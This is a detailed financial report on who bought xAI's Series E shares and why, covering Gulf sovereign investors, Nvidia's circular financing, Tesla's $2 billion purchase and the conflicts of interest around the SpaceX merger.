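When SpaceX listed in June, the research firm Morningstar valued the entire company at $780 billion, less than half of what the offering price implied, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The merger had valued SpaceX and xAI together at $1.25 trillion. Morningstar's total covers rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service as well as xAI, so it cannot show how much of the difference was due to xAI. Even if Morningstar had valued xAI at nothing, its estimate for the rest of SpaceX would still be $220 billion below the merger value.

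## Which investment funds and Gulf states bought shares?

The fund managers Fidelity, StepStone and Baron Capital bought Series E shares, as did state investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. xAI did not say how much any of them paid. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion, the largest purchase any buyer has announced, though it was not on xAI's January list of investors. The Gulf investors got very few votes for their money, but investors can also influence a company in other ways.

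### American fund managers

Fidelity runs mutual funds, which pool many people's savings. It managed $7.1 trillion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so even a billion-dollar purchase would be a tiny part of its business. Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Abu Dhabi's MGX had invested in xAI earlier, in the Series C of December 2024, according to Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Any shares they bought then had more than tripled in value on paper by the Series E.

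Fidelity's Contrafund had about $176 billion in assets in late 2025. On 30 October it held $127 million of xAI's Series C stock and $54 million of xAI common stock, according to Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2025). Together these were about 0.1% of the fund. The common stock probably came from a stake in X, whose owners received xAI common stock in the March 2025 merger. Contrafund also held stakes in two of xAI's competitors, with $237 million in OpenAI and $114 million in Anthropic. Its SpaceX shares were worth $3.1 billion, 17 times as much as its xAI shares.

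Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026) shows that SpaceX was Contrafund's third-largest holding by July 2026, at $11.1 billion. Any Series E shares had become SpaceX stock by then, and the listing does not show them separately. Fidelity's parent company held 302.6 million SpaceX shares on 30 June, according to Equibles' *Position in EH*, a page of data from regulatory filings. That total does not show how much Fidelity bought in the Series E either. The entire round converted into only about 184 million SpaceX shares, adjusted for the stock split, so Fidelity must have acquired much of its stake in other ways.

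Baron Capital is far smaller, with $54.7 billion under management, but it depends much more on Musk. Its founder wrote in *Letter from Ron* (Baron, 2026) that Tesla, SpaceX and xAI had produced $20 billion of the $61 billion in profits the firm had earned since 1982. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX shares made up 28.9% of its assets. They were worth $14.9 billion and had cost $2.0 billion. That cost covers converted xAI shares as well as the SpaceX shares Baron Capital had bought since its first purchase in 2017, so the firm can have supplied only a small part of the $20 billion round.

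One Baron Capital portfolio, with $1.8 billion in assets, bought more xAI shares in the last quarter of 2025, according to its manager, Lippert, in *Baron Opportunity Strategy*. The purchase was probably smaller than $5.7 million, the size of the portfolio's fifth-largest net purchase, because xAI is not among the top five. xAI added about 1.5 percentage points to the portfolio's return that quarter, or roughly $27 million. Baron Capital values xAI at the price of recent share sales, and the Series E had doubled that price. The portfolio bought its new shares at the higher price, so the gain came from shares it already owned.

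The second is the Baron First Principles ETF, a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. It started on 12 December 2025, so it very likely paid the Series E price for its xAI shares. *Ron Baron's SpaceX ETF Bet Gets Diluted* (sumit, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the fund had 5.4% of its $93 million in xAI, or about $5 million. Those shares became SpaceX stock in February. In April Baron valued SpaceX at about $1.25 trillion, the figure from the merger, which made a former Series E share worth exactly what the fund had paid for it. The fund's SpaceX holding had risen from $25 million to $30 million by the end of March, and all the gain must have come from the shares that were SpaceX stock from the start.

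American rules normally stop a fund like this from putting more than 15% of its money into assets that are hard to sell. This one had nearly 27% in SpaceX and xAI together. It stayed within the rules by classifying its SpaceX shares as "less liquid" instead of "illiquid", on the grounds that investors traded them often enough. Funds that must repay savers on demand can hold only a limited amount of private stock, which is one reason companies that need tens of billions of dollars also raise money from governments.

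StepStone invests in private companies and funds, largely for institutions. Pennsylvania's pension system for state employees (PA SERS) hired it for this work, according to the system's *2025 Q4 Private Equity Performance Update*. StepStone had also backed Musk before. One of its funds had held about $10 million of SpaceX stock, or 1% of the fund's assets, according to CapEdge.

### Saudi Arabia's $3 billion

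HUMAIN described its $3 billion investment as part of the Series E and said it had become "a significant minority shareholder". At $75.46 a share, $3 billion would have bought 39.8 million shares. The investment equals 15% of the announced round, but only about 1.2% of xAI at the post-money valuation.

HUMAIN invested days before SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, according to Converge Digest. If so, it paid in late January and accounted for about half of the $5.9 billion in preferred stock that xAI sold between New Year and the merger. That timing would also mean xAI had issued at most $16.4 billion of Series E shares by the day it announced the round. HUMAIN may already have agreed to invest by then, as one of the unnamed "other key partners", or it may have joined later to make up a shortfall.

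xAI and HUMAIN had also agreed in November 2025 to develop more than 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia and to deploy Grok there. The planned capacity is about half the one gigawatt that Lippert gives for Colossus II. This business relationship makes HUMAIN a strategic investor in the usual sense, although xAI used that label only for Nvidia and Cisco.

The Saudi data centers were still at the planning stage in February 2026, according to *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN* (Bowden, 2026). Their progress depends partly on the US government, which since October 2023 has required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates.

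### What Qatar and Abu Dhabi want from AI

QIA is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests the country's surplus. The government set it up in 2005 to protect and increase Qatar's financial assets and diversify the economy, according to W.Media's *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise*. Qatar earns most of its export income from gas and oil, and shares in AI companies are another way to earn money.

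QIA also has a political reason to invest in America. It has pledged to put $500 billion into the United States, and Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) presented its xAI investment as part of that pledge. In September 2025, QIA committed about $1 billion to a data center venture with the American investment firm Blue Owl.

QIA has said it looks for "best in class technology, proven business models, and exceptional management teams". xAI hardly had a proven business model, since its AI revenue was small. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a better match, and QIA kept buying its shares. Anthropic had previously ignored Middle Eastern state money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), but in September 2025 it named QIA as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round.

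QIA bought more Anthropic stock in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, and again in May. Zawya reported that the May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the new money. That was more than five times its value when QIA first invested, but part of the increase was cash from new investors, so QIA's first shares rose by less. Contrafund's Anthropic stock from two earlier rounds is a better guide to the gain per share. Both holdings rose about 4.2 times in value between October 2025 and July 2026.

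MGX has a narrower purpose than QIA. Abu Dhabi created it in 2024 to invest in AI and related technology, with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. According to StrictlyVC, MGX and QIA both invested in Anthropic's February 2026 round. MGX was also one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project.

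Fidelity, QIA and MGX had thus all invested in xAI's competitors too. Their purchases of xAI shares show that they expected AI to become very valuable and were willing to pay xAI's price for a share of it, but the purchases are weak evidence that they expected xAI to beat OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How much say did the Gulf investors get?

People worry about foreign governments investing in an American AI developer because a government may want more than a financial return. It could press the company over what its chatbot says about that government, or over which accounts its social network promotes or removes. It could also try to obtain model designs or the private messages of the government's critics.

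The last of these has a precedent. In 2022 a jury in California convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he passed on information about users. xAI owned the same network when HUMAIN invested. But the case is also a reason not to put too much weight on shareholdings, because the scheme worked by paying an employee and did not require owning stock.

xAI's share terms support the usual reply that minority shareholders have little control. The table, based on figures from SpaceX, shows the effect of giving each Series A share ten votes. It leaves out X's and SpaceX's shares, and its Series E row includes the shares sold in January.

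| xAI preferred stock | Shares (millions) | Original price of those shares | Votes per share | Share of preferred votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 750 | $0.75 billion | 10 | 86% |
| Series B | 585 | $7.0 billion | 1 | 7% |
| Series C | 277 | $6.0 billion | 1 | 3% |
| Series D | 120 | $4.4 billion | 1 | 1% |
| Series E | 257 | $19.4 billion | 1 | 3% |

Series E investors supplied more than half of the money in the table but received about 3% of the votes, while Series A holders had 86% of the votes after supplying 2% of the money. HUMAIN's shares carried less than half a percent of the votes. These percentages leave out common stock, whose holders also voted, so the true figures were lower. Even voting together, Series E investors could not have outvoted the Series A holders on matters that shareholders decided as one group.

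The merger kept this arrangement. Series A shares became SpaceX Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share, and the other series became Class A stock, which carries one. HUMAIN's $3 billion was about 0.24% of the combined company's valuation at the merger.

So the Gulf investors could not control xAI through their shares, but that doesn't settle what they could learn about the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, can review any foreign purchase that gives control of an American business. It can also review a minority stake of any size in a company that deals in critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a part in certain decisions.

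Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but one rule requires them when a mainly state-owned investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in such a company. HUMAIN acquired far less than that. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has looked at a deal. Large investors also often negotiate rights beyond the votes attached to their shares, such as receiving regular financial reports or sending an observer to board meetings. Private companies seldom publish these agreements.

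A shareholder can also have influence because the company needs its money. HUMAIN's $3 billion was equal to almost a quarter of what xAI and X spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. A company that expects to ask for such sums again has a reason to keep the investor happy, even if the investor has few votes, and a stronger reason if the investor is also helping to build its data centers. This influence seems a more realistic worry than a shareholder vote, though it is harder to measure. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 probably reduced it by giving the company access to many more investors.

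The merger made the Gulf investments more sensitive. The investors had bought shares in a chatbot developer and a social network, and within weeks they owned part of a company that launches satellites for the American military.

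## Why did Nvidia and Cisco invest in their own customer?

Nvidia sells xAI the chips used to train Grok, so more money for xAI meant more orders for Nvidia. Cisco sells networking equipment to companies that build AI data centers. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at up to $2 billion, but the SpaceX stock Nvidia later disclosed suggests it was closer to $10 billion, about half of the Series E.

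### What the two suppliers gain

Colossus I alone houses about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to StorageNewsletter. Nvidia also sells much of the equipment that links GPUs, and in 2026 it added a general-purpose processor called Vera. *SpaceX IPO Frenzy Gets Fresh AI Fuel* (Sri, 2026) reported in May that Nvidia had delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Nvidia releases a new generation of data center chips about once a year, so an AI developer that wants to keep up has to buy new chips regularly. The day before xAI announced the Series E, Musk praised Nvidia's new Rubin chip. SiliconANGLE took his praise as a hint that xAI would use Rubin to expand Colossus, and reported that the chip can run a trained model at a tenth of the previous generation's cost.

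Nvidia helped xAI by buying shares, because xAI wanted more chips than its revenue could pay for. The investment also gave xAI a reason to keep using Nvidia's chips instead of trying a rival's, and Nvidia would profit if xAI did well.

Cisco's reasons are probably similar. It makes switches, which carry data between a data center's GPUs. xAI credited both companies with helping it build large GPU clusters, but did not say which Cisco equipment it uses. In October 2025, Cisco introduced switches, some with built-in Nvidia technology, for companies that rent out AI computing (Cisco, 2025).

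Nvidia also competes with Cisco in data center networking. Nvidia's revenue from that business grew 142% in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Customers that buy GPUs from Nvidia can easily buy their networking equipment there too, so Cisco had good reason to build a relationship with xAI, one of the biggest buyers of GPUs.

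Cisco already had ties to several of the round's other investors. In May 2025, Cisco (2025) announced that it would join HUMAIN's alliance to build AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. It also joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group whose founding partners include MGX, Nvidia and xAI, according to Converge Digest.

Cisco probably invested far less than Nvidia. In 2024 Cisco set up a $1 billion fund for AI companies, which it had to divide among several, including the French developer Mistral. Cisco could have invested more than the fund held, but nothing suggests that it put billions into xAI.

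### Did Nvidia invest $2 billion or $10 billion?

The $2 billion figure dates from 8 October 2025. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal*, the plan was to raise $7 billion to $8 billion in equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12 billion in debt.

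That $20 billion was mostly debt, so it was separate from the $20 billion that xAI announced in January, which was almost entirely preferred stock. The matching totals have caused confusion about which deal Nvidia's money was for. In January, Bloomberg's report on the Series E mentioned Nvidia's planned $2 billion as if it were meant for that round. In August 2026, a Bloomberg article again placed it in the chip vehicle.

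The August article *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (Doan, 2026) also provided the best evidence of what Nvidia bought. On 30 June 2026, Nvidia held about 122.8 million SpaceX shares, worth nearly $21 billion. If it had spent $2 billion on Series E stock, it would have had only 19 million shares after the merger and the later stock split, the number Tesla got for the same sum. At the Series E price, Nvidia's entire holding would have cost $12.9 billion.

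Nvidia could have bought some of its xAI shares at lower prices in earlier rounds, but that cannot explain most of the gap. In the fiscal year to January 2025, when xAI sold its Series B and Series C stock, Nvidia's net investment in all private companies was $1.3 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), which reproduces a table from Nvidia's annual report. Even if all of that money had gone to xAI at the low Series B price, those shares and $2 billion of Series E stock would have become about 97 million SpaceX shares, well short of 122.8 million.

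Nvidia is also unlikely to have bought most of its SpaceX shares when SpaceX listed in June. In the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) moved $12.3 billion of investments out of its private holdings, mainly because the companies had gone public. Shares bought at the listing would never have been among those holdings. The $12.3 billion is close to the $12.9 billion that Nvidia's SpaceX stake was worth at the merger price, so Nvidia very likely owned nearly all of that stake before the listing.

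TechSpot reported that Nvidia put $10 billion into xAI's $20 billion round. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with that figure but do not confirm it. Nvidia added $16.5 billion to its private investments in the six months to 25 January 2026, when xAI sold most or all of the Series E. A $10 billion purchase would have become about 95 million SpaceX shares, and earlier or later purchases could account for the other 28 million.

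Only part of Nvidia's investment can date from January, when TechSpot says it was made. xAI issued $5.9 billion of preferred stock between New Year and the merger, so Nvidia must have received at least $4.1 billion of its xAI shares in 2025. If HUMAIN's $3 billion also arrived in January, that minimum rises to $7.1 billion.

Nvidia most likely made two investments, one of up to $2 billion in the vehicle that bought the chips and one of about $10 billion in Series E stock. The evidence for the stock purchase is much stronger. Nvidia's accounts show $1.0 billion in infrastructure funds in April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) and $3.3 billion in infrastructure financiers in July. These totals may include the chip vehicle, but Nvidia doesn't break them down. If the vehicle is included, Nvidia had probably paid in no more than half of the $2 billion by April.

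A $10 billion purchase would have made Nvidia by far the largest known buyer in the round. Nvidia and HUMAIN together would have bought two-thirds of the stock, leaving about $6.4 billion for all the other investors. Most of the money would have come from companies that also did business with xAI, which would make the $230 billion valuation weaker evidence of what a purely financial investor would have paid.

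### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia pays $2 billion for new shares in an AI company. Nvidia does not record the payment as an expense, because it has exchanged cash for shares of equal value. The AI company raises $18 billion more from other investors and lenders and orders $20 billion of Nvidia's chips. When Nvidia delivers them, it records $20 billion of revenue, 10% of which came from its own investment.

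In the fiscal year to January 2026, Nvidia kept 71.1% of its revenue after the cost of making its products. At that margin, Nvidia would spend $5.8 billion making the chips in the example and earn a gross profit of $14.2 billion. If the AI company fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia is still $12.2 billion ahead, before other expenses and taxes.

Nvidia could have helped xAI just as much by cutting the price by $2 billion. It would have ended up with the same amount of cash, but its accounts would have looked different.

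| Billions | Nvidia invests $2 billion | Nvidia cuts the price by $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays for chips | $20.0 | $18.0 |
| Nvidia pays for shares | $2.0 | $0 |
| Net cash to Nvidia | $18.0 | $18.0 |
| Revenue | $20.0 | $18.0 |
| Gross profit | $14.2 | $12.2 |
| Shares that Nvidia owns | $2.0 | $0 |

The higher revenue is legitimate if the shares are really worth $2 billion. If a supplier overpays a customer for something, American accounting rules generally require the supplier to subtract the excess from its revenue. But an overpayment is hard to detect in a private round, because the only recent share price is the one the supplier and the other investors just agreed to.

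The supplier's investment can also increase orders by more than the amount invested. Suppose the $20 billion consists of $8 billion in equity and $12 billion in loans, close to the split reported for xAI's chip vehicle. Nvidia's $2 billion is a quarter of the equity. Without it, lenders would have less equity to protect them and might also lend a quarter less, or $9 billion. The customer could then afford only $15 billion of chips, so Nvidia's $2 billion would have added $5 billion of orders.

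A $10 billion investment from Nvidia could cover half of a $20 billion chip order. Nvidia's gross profit on the order would still exceed its investment by $4.2 billion. At its usual margin, Nvidia needs about $14 billion of extra chip sales to earn back $10 billion. A fund such as Fidelity's sells no chips and can earn a return only from the shares, so Nvidia could afford to pay a higher price for xAI than a fund could.

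This reasoning applies only to sales that Nvidia would not have made otherwise. If other customers would have bought the same chips at the same price, the investment brought Nvidia no extra revenue and has to be judged by how its xAI shares perform. Probably only some of Nvidia's sales to xAI were extra, since demand for its chips was strong but xAI's purchases depended on outside money.

### Do such deals inflate demand?

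Nvidia bought another $2 billion of stock in CoreWeave, one of its main customers, which rents out computing power. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the purchase the latest of many circular deals that had raised AI valuations and added to fears of a bubble. Critics worry that Nvidia's sales make demand for AI look stronger than it is, because some buyers are spending Nvidia's money. Investors who see those sales may then put more money into AI companies, which buy more chips.

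Nvidia's net investment in private companies was $17.4 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, about 8% of its revenue of $215.9 billion. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, the other 92% of revenue would have come from other sources. By this rough measure, circular financing cannot have produced most of the demand.

But the proportion is rising quickly. In the next six months, Nvidia's net investment in private companies was $31.0 billion, or 17% of its revenue. That percentage overstates circular sales in one way, because some of the money went to companies that buy few or no chips. But it leaves out the loans that Nvidia's investments help customers get, and Nvidia's promises to rent computing power from companies that buy its chips. Those promises came to $36 billion in July 2026.

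Another company was willing to pay for the use of xAI's chips, which is some evidence that the demand was real. According to StorageNewsletter, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus I until May 2029, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The evidence would be stronger if Nvidia didn't also own part of Anthropic. Some of Nvidia's money may have gone through Anthropic to SpaceX as rent for Nvidia chips, and so raised the value of Nvidia's SpaceX shares.

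Critics also say that investing in customers could add to a supplier's losses in a downturn. When its customers run into trouble, the supplier loses money on its shares in them as well as losing orders. In the example above, suppose the AI company cancels a second $20 billion order and its shares fall by 80%. Nvidia would miss out on $14.2 billion of gross profit and lose $1.6 billion on its $2 billion investment. On a $10 billion investment, it would lose $8 billion.

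Nvidia could easily survive such losses, since its net income in the quarter to July 2026 was $59.7 billion, nearly three times the value of its SpaceX stake. The AI companies that depend on its money are more exposed. If chip sales fell sharply, Nvidia would have less to invest just when those companies found it hardest to raise money elsewhere. They might then have to cancel orders as well.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the investments in November 2025 as a way to make sure all the top AI models run on Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025). "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said. In its annual report, Nvidia says the investments support its technology plans and the wider AI industry, and warns that it may never earn a return on them.

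Huang explains why the investments are good for Nvidia but does little to answer the critics. If Nvidia has to invest in AI developers to ensure they use its chips, some of its orders do depend on its own money. The stronger reply is that other investors and lenders still pay for most of what Nvidia sells. That reply will weaken if Nvidia's investments keep growing faster than its revenue.

### Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

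By August 2026 Nvidia also had a stake of about $30 billion in OpenAI, according to TechSpot. That is roughly three times what it seems to have paid for its Series E shares, but far less than the $100 billion it had discussed with OpenAI in September 2025. Huang later told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would decide on one funding round at a time (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). TechSpot also lists an investment in Anthropic but gives no amount.

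Nvidia has taken on a much bigger risk for OpenAI than its shares in the company. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate that rents a data center site in Ohio. If the affiliate fails to pay, Nvidia may have to pay instead. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in stages as the buildings are finished, and Nvidia expects the first stage in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.

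| Company | Nvidia's stake | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $30 billion | August 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | nearly $21 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | amount not reported by TechSpot | August 2026 |

These stakes have probably changed since the summer. At the end of July, Nvidia had conditionally promised another $25 billion to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, and expected to pay $18 billion of it by the end of January 2027.

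Most of the value of Nvidia's SpaceX stake now depends on rockets and satellites, because xAI made up only a fifth of the combined company's value when SpaceX and xAI merged. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on how well those companies do in AI. Like Fidelity, QIA and MGX, Nvidia also backed xAI's rivals, so its Series E purchase doesn't show that it expected xAI to win.

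## What part did Tesla and Musk's associates play?

Tesla, which Musk runs, paid $2 billion at the Series E price and received SpaceX stock in return. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, also bought Series E shares. SpaceX had invested $2 billion in the previous round. Musk ran both the buyer and the seller in the Tesla and SpaceX purchases, so the companies' other shareholders had reason to ask whether the price was fair.

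### Tesla's shareholder vote

Stephen Hawk, a psychiatrist and longtime Tesla investor, put a proposal to a vote at Tesla's annual meeting on 6 November 2025. It asked the board to authorize an investment in xAI and left the amount and form to the directors. Hawk argued that Tesla's cars already used Grok, and that a stake would give Tesla access to xAI's technology and possibly a good return. The board took no position. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal because it thought the board should make the decision, though it did not necessarily object to the investment itself.

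Shareholders cast 1.06 billion votes for the proposal and 916.3 million against, while more than 473 million abstained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025). Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support. Excluding abstentions, support was almost 54%. Later accounts simplified the result in opposite ways. Teslarati wrote that shareholders had approved a possible stake, while Korosec wrote that they had voted against one in *Tesla invested $2B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

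The totals do not show how Musk voted. Glass Lewis put his share of the voting power at about 15% in September 2025, or roughly 500 million votes. If he cast them in favor, they made up nearly half of the yes votes, and only about 38% of the yes or no votes from other shareholders were yes.

The vote was advisory, so the board was free to invest anyway. Ten weeks later it did.

### What Tesla bought

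Tesla signed the agreement on 16 January 2026 and told its shareholders on 28 January, in its quarterly results. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted the investment among several surprises for shareholders that day. Tesla signed ten days after xAI announced the completed round, which is another reason to treat Tesla's money as an addition to the $20 billion.

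The purchase depended on regulatory approval, which Tesla expected in the first quarter, according to EVMagz. The approval most likely involved the antitrust review that American law requires before many large share purchases. Tesla was still waiting for approval when SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, so Tesla received SpaceX common stock when it completed the purchase on 12 March.

The number of shares shows what price Tesla paid.

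| Step | Shares |
|---|---|
| xAI shares that $2 billion buys at $75.46 each | 26,504,108 |
| SpaceX shares at the merger's exchange ratio of 0.1433 | 3,798,039 |
| SpaceX shares after the five-for-one split | 18,990,195 |

The last figure exactly matches the holding that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) reports from SpaceX's prospectus, so Tesla paid the same price as the other Series E investors.

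Tesla ended up with SpaceX common stock, which lacks the liquidation preference of the xAI stock it had agreed to buy. xAI was also only a fifth of the merged company. Musk led Tesla, xAI and SpaceX, so he very probably knew on 16 January that a merger was possible. It is unclear whether Tesla's other directors did.

Tesla now owns only about 0.15% of SpaceX but accounts for the stake as one that gives it significant influence (Tesla, 2026). American accounting rules usually presume such influence only when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Tesla probably treats this stake differently because Musk runs both companies.

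According to Quartz (2026), Tesla recorded an unrealized gain of $1.005 billion on its SpaceX shares in the second quarter of 2026, about half of what it had invested. Tesla's net income for that quarter was $1.11 billion, so its profit would have been far smaller without the gain. The gain is weak evidence that $75.46 a share was a fair price for xAI in January, because investors who bought SpaceX stock in June were also paying for rockets and satellites.

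### Tesla's reasons for investing

According to Capacity, Tesla told shareholders that it was bringing AI into the physical world while xAI was developing digital AI such as Grok. The two companies signed a framework agreement in connection with the investment. Musk said of the possibility that xAI could speed up Tesla's progress, "why should we not do that?"

On 11 March, the day before the purchase closed, Musk said a joint project called Macrohard, or Digital Optimus, was part of the investment agreement. According to Teslarati, a Tesla model would process the last five seconds of a computer's screen video, along with keyboard and mouse actions, and carry out the immediate task, while Grok would do the planning. The system could do office work like accounting.

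The potential value of working with xAI is not a strong reason for Tesla to buy its shares. Tesla's cars used Grok before Tesla owned any part of xAI, and companies often license each other's software or develop products together without a $2 billion investment. The case for investing would be stronger if xAI had refused to cooperate on these terms without the money, but neither company has publicly claimed this.

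Tesla also sells xAI large batteries called Megapacks. Its revenue from xAI was $430.1 million in 2025, mostly from these batteries, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*. Korosec called the investment "a truly circular deal", and xAI will probably spend some of Tesla's money on Tesla batteries.

However, the profit on those orders is too small to explain the investment. In the first quarter of 2026, Tesla sold SpaceX $87 million of Megapacks that cost it $65 million, a gross margin of about 25%. At that margin, Tesla would need almost $8 billion of extra sales to earn back $2 billion, which is more than 18 years of sales at the 2025 rate. Nvidia's margin is much higher, so it would need only $2.8 billion of sales to earn back the same amount.

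### SpaceX's purchase of Series D stock

In 2025, SpaceX bought about 55 million xAI Series D shares at $36.56 each, for $2.0 billion. Tesla paid the same amount a few months later for fewer than half as many shares. At the Series E price, SpaceX's shares were worth about $4.2 billion.

SpaceX's purchase matters for the valuation because Musk controlled SpaceX, and it bought almost a third of the $6.4 billion Series D at a price that roughly matched his own valuation of xAI and X. Outside investors supplied most of the money in that round. Tesla had no comparable effect on the Series E price, because other investors had already paid that price when Tesla signed.

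SpaceX's smaller shareholders had less protection than Tesla's, who had an advisory vote and learned of their company's purchase within two weeks. SpaceX was still private in 2025, and Musk had most of its votes. The company planned to adopt a written policy for reviewing deals with insiders only when it listed in June 2026, too late to cover the Series D purchase or the xAI merger. Its directors may have reviewed such deals before then.

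### Valor Equity Partners and Antonio Gracias

Valor, based in Chicago, was the first investor xAI named in its January announcement, though Nvidia and HUMAIN seem to have supplied about two-thirds of the money. Antonio Gracias, Valor's founder and chief executive, is a SpaceX director, and Valor has owned SpaceX stock since at least 2020.

SpaceX attributes 503.4 million of its shares to Gracias through 30 Valor entities, as of 1 May 2026. The shares made up about 4% of the company and were worth $53 billion at the merger price. Gracias disclaims ownership of them beyond his own financial interest. Much of that value probably belongs to Valor's clients, since investment firms mostly manage other people's money.

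At least 319 million of Valor's SpaceX shares must have come from purchases outside the Series E, because all the Series E shares together became about 184 million SpaceX shares. Valor's total therefore does not show how much it invested in the round. Two of the 30 entities, VG AI Holdings and VSV II XAI Holdings, have names that suggest they held xAI stock. Together they owned 2.0 million SpaceX shares, worth about $209 million at the merger price. Other Valor funds may also have bought xAI stock, so $209 million is not an upper limit.

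Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI, which gave it another reason to want the round to succeed. New equity made xAI more likely to pay its rent, so Valor, like Nvidia, could gain from the round even if its new shares did badly.

The merger created another conflict of interest for Gracias, because he was a director of SpaceX, the buyer, and his firm, Valor, had invested in both companies. Valor gained from a high price for xAI if it owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX, and from a low price if it owned a larger percentage of SpaceX. Valor's stake in xAI is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which applied.

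### Why shared control casts doubt on the price

In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller bargain against each other, which protects each side's shareholders and usually leads to a reasonable price. This protection weakens when one person has power over both companies, because that person may gain more on one side than they lose on the other.

Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. In May 2026 he owned about 38% of SpaceX, not counting options and stock he had yet to earn. If Tesla overpaid SpaceX by $100 for SpaceX shares, Musk would lose about $20 through his Tesla stock and gain about $38 through his SpaceX stock, a net gain of about $18. Tesla's other shareholders would lose about $80. At these percentages, Musk would benefit from any overpayment, even though he is Tesla's largest shareholder.

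This does not show that Tesla overpaid. Musk also has reasons to protect Tesla, including a pay award that depends on its market value and profits. But Tesla was worth so much that an overpayment of a few hundred million dollars would hardly have affected its share price or his award.

Courts usually leave business decisions to a company's directors, but Delaware courts examine the process and price much more closely when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. Musk clearly controls SpaceX, where he had 85% of the votes before it listed. His control of Tesla is more debatable because his stake is much smaller. A Delaware court had treated him as Tesla's controlling shareholder in a case about his 2018 pay award. The state's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 without deciding whether he was one, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s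 Rescission*. Tesla has since moved its legal home to Texas, so a suit over the xAI purchase would probably have to go to a Texas court.

### Critics and lawsuits

The news site Electrek has been one of the harshest critics of Tesla's investment. After the November vote, Electrek (2025) described the proposal as a bailout of Musk's private company and accused him of founding xAI to compete with Tesla. It called xAI a "cash furnace" when Tesla disclosed the purchase.

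"Bailout" is too strong a word for Tesla's deal. Other investors had bought or were buying $19.4 billion of Series E stock, so xAI would not have collapsed without Tesla. But xAI was spending money fast. At the rate xAI and X spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, Tesla's $2 billion would last about eight weeks.

The complaint about competition is more serious. If Musk should have developed this technology inside Tesla, Tesla paid $2 billion for a tiny stake in something its shareholders should already have owned.

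Shareholders had made a similar complaint in court before the investment. In May and June 2024, three groups filed derivative suits in Delaware, suing on Tesla's behalf, which meant any damages would go to the company. The plaintiffs included a Rhode Island government pension fund and an Ohio union pension fund. They accused Musk of redirecting Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X and of selling Tesla stock on inside information, and they accused the board of failing to stop him, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026).

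Musk and the other directors called the claims "a laundry list of disagreements" and argued that investors should be thanking him for Tesla's stock returns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). High returns do not disprove the accusation, because a company can do well and still lose something valuable to its chief executive's other business.

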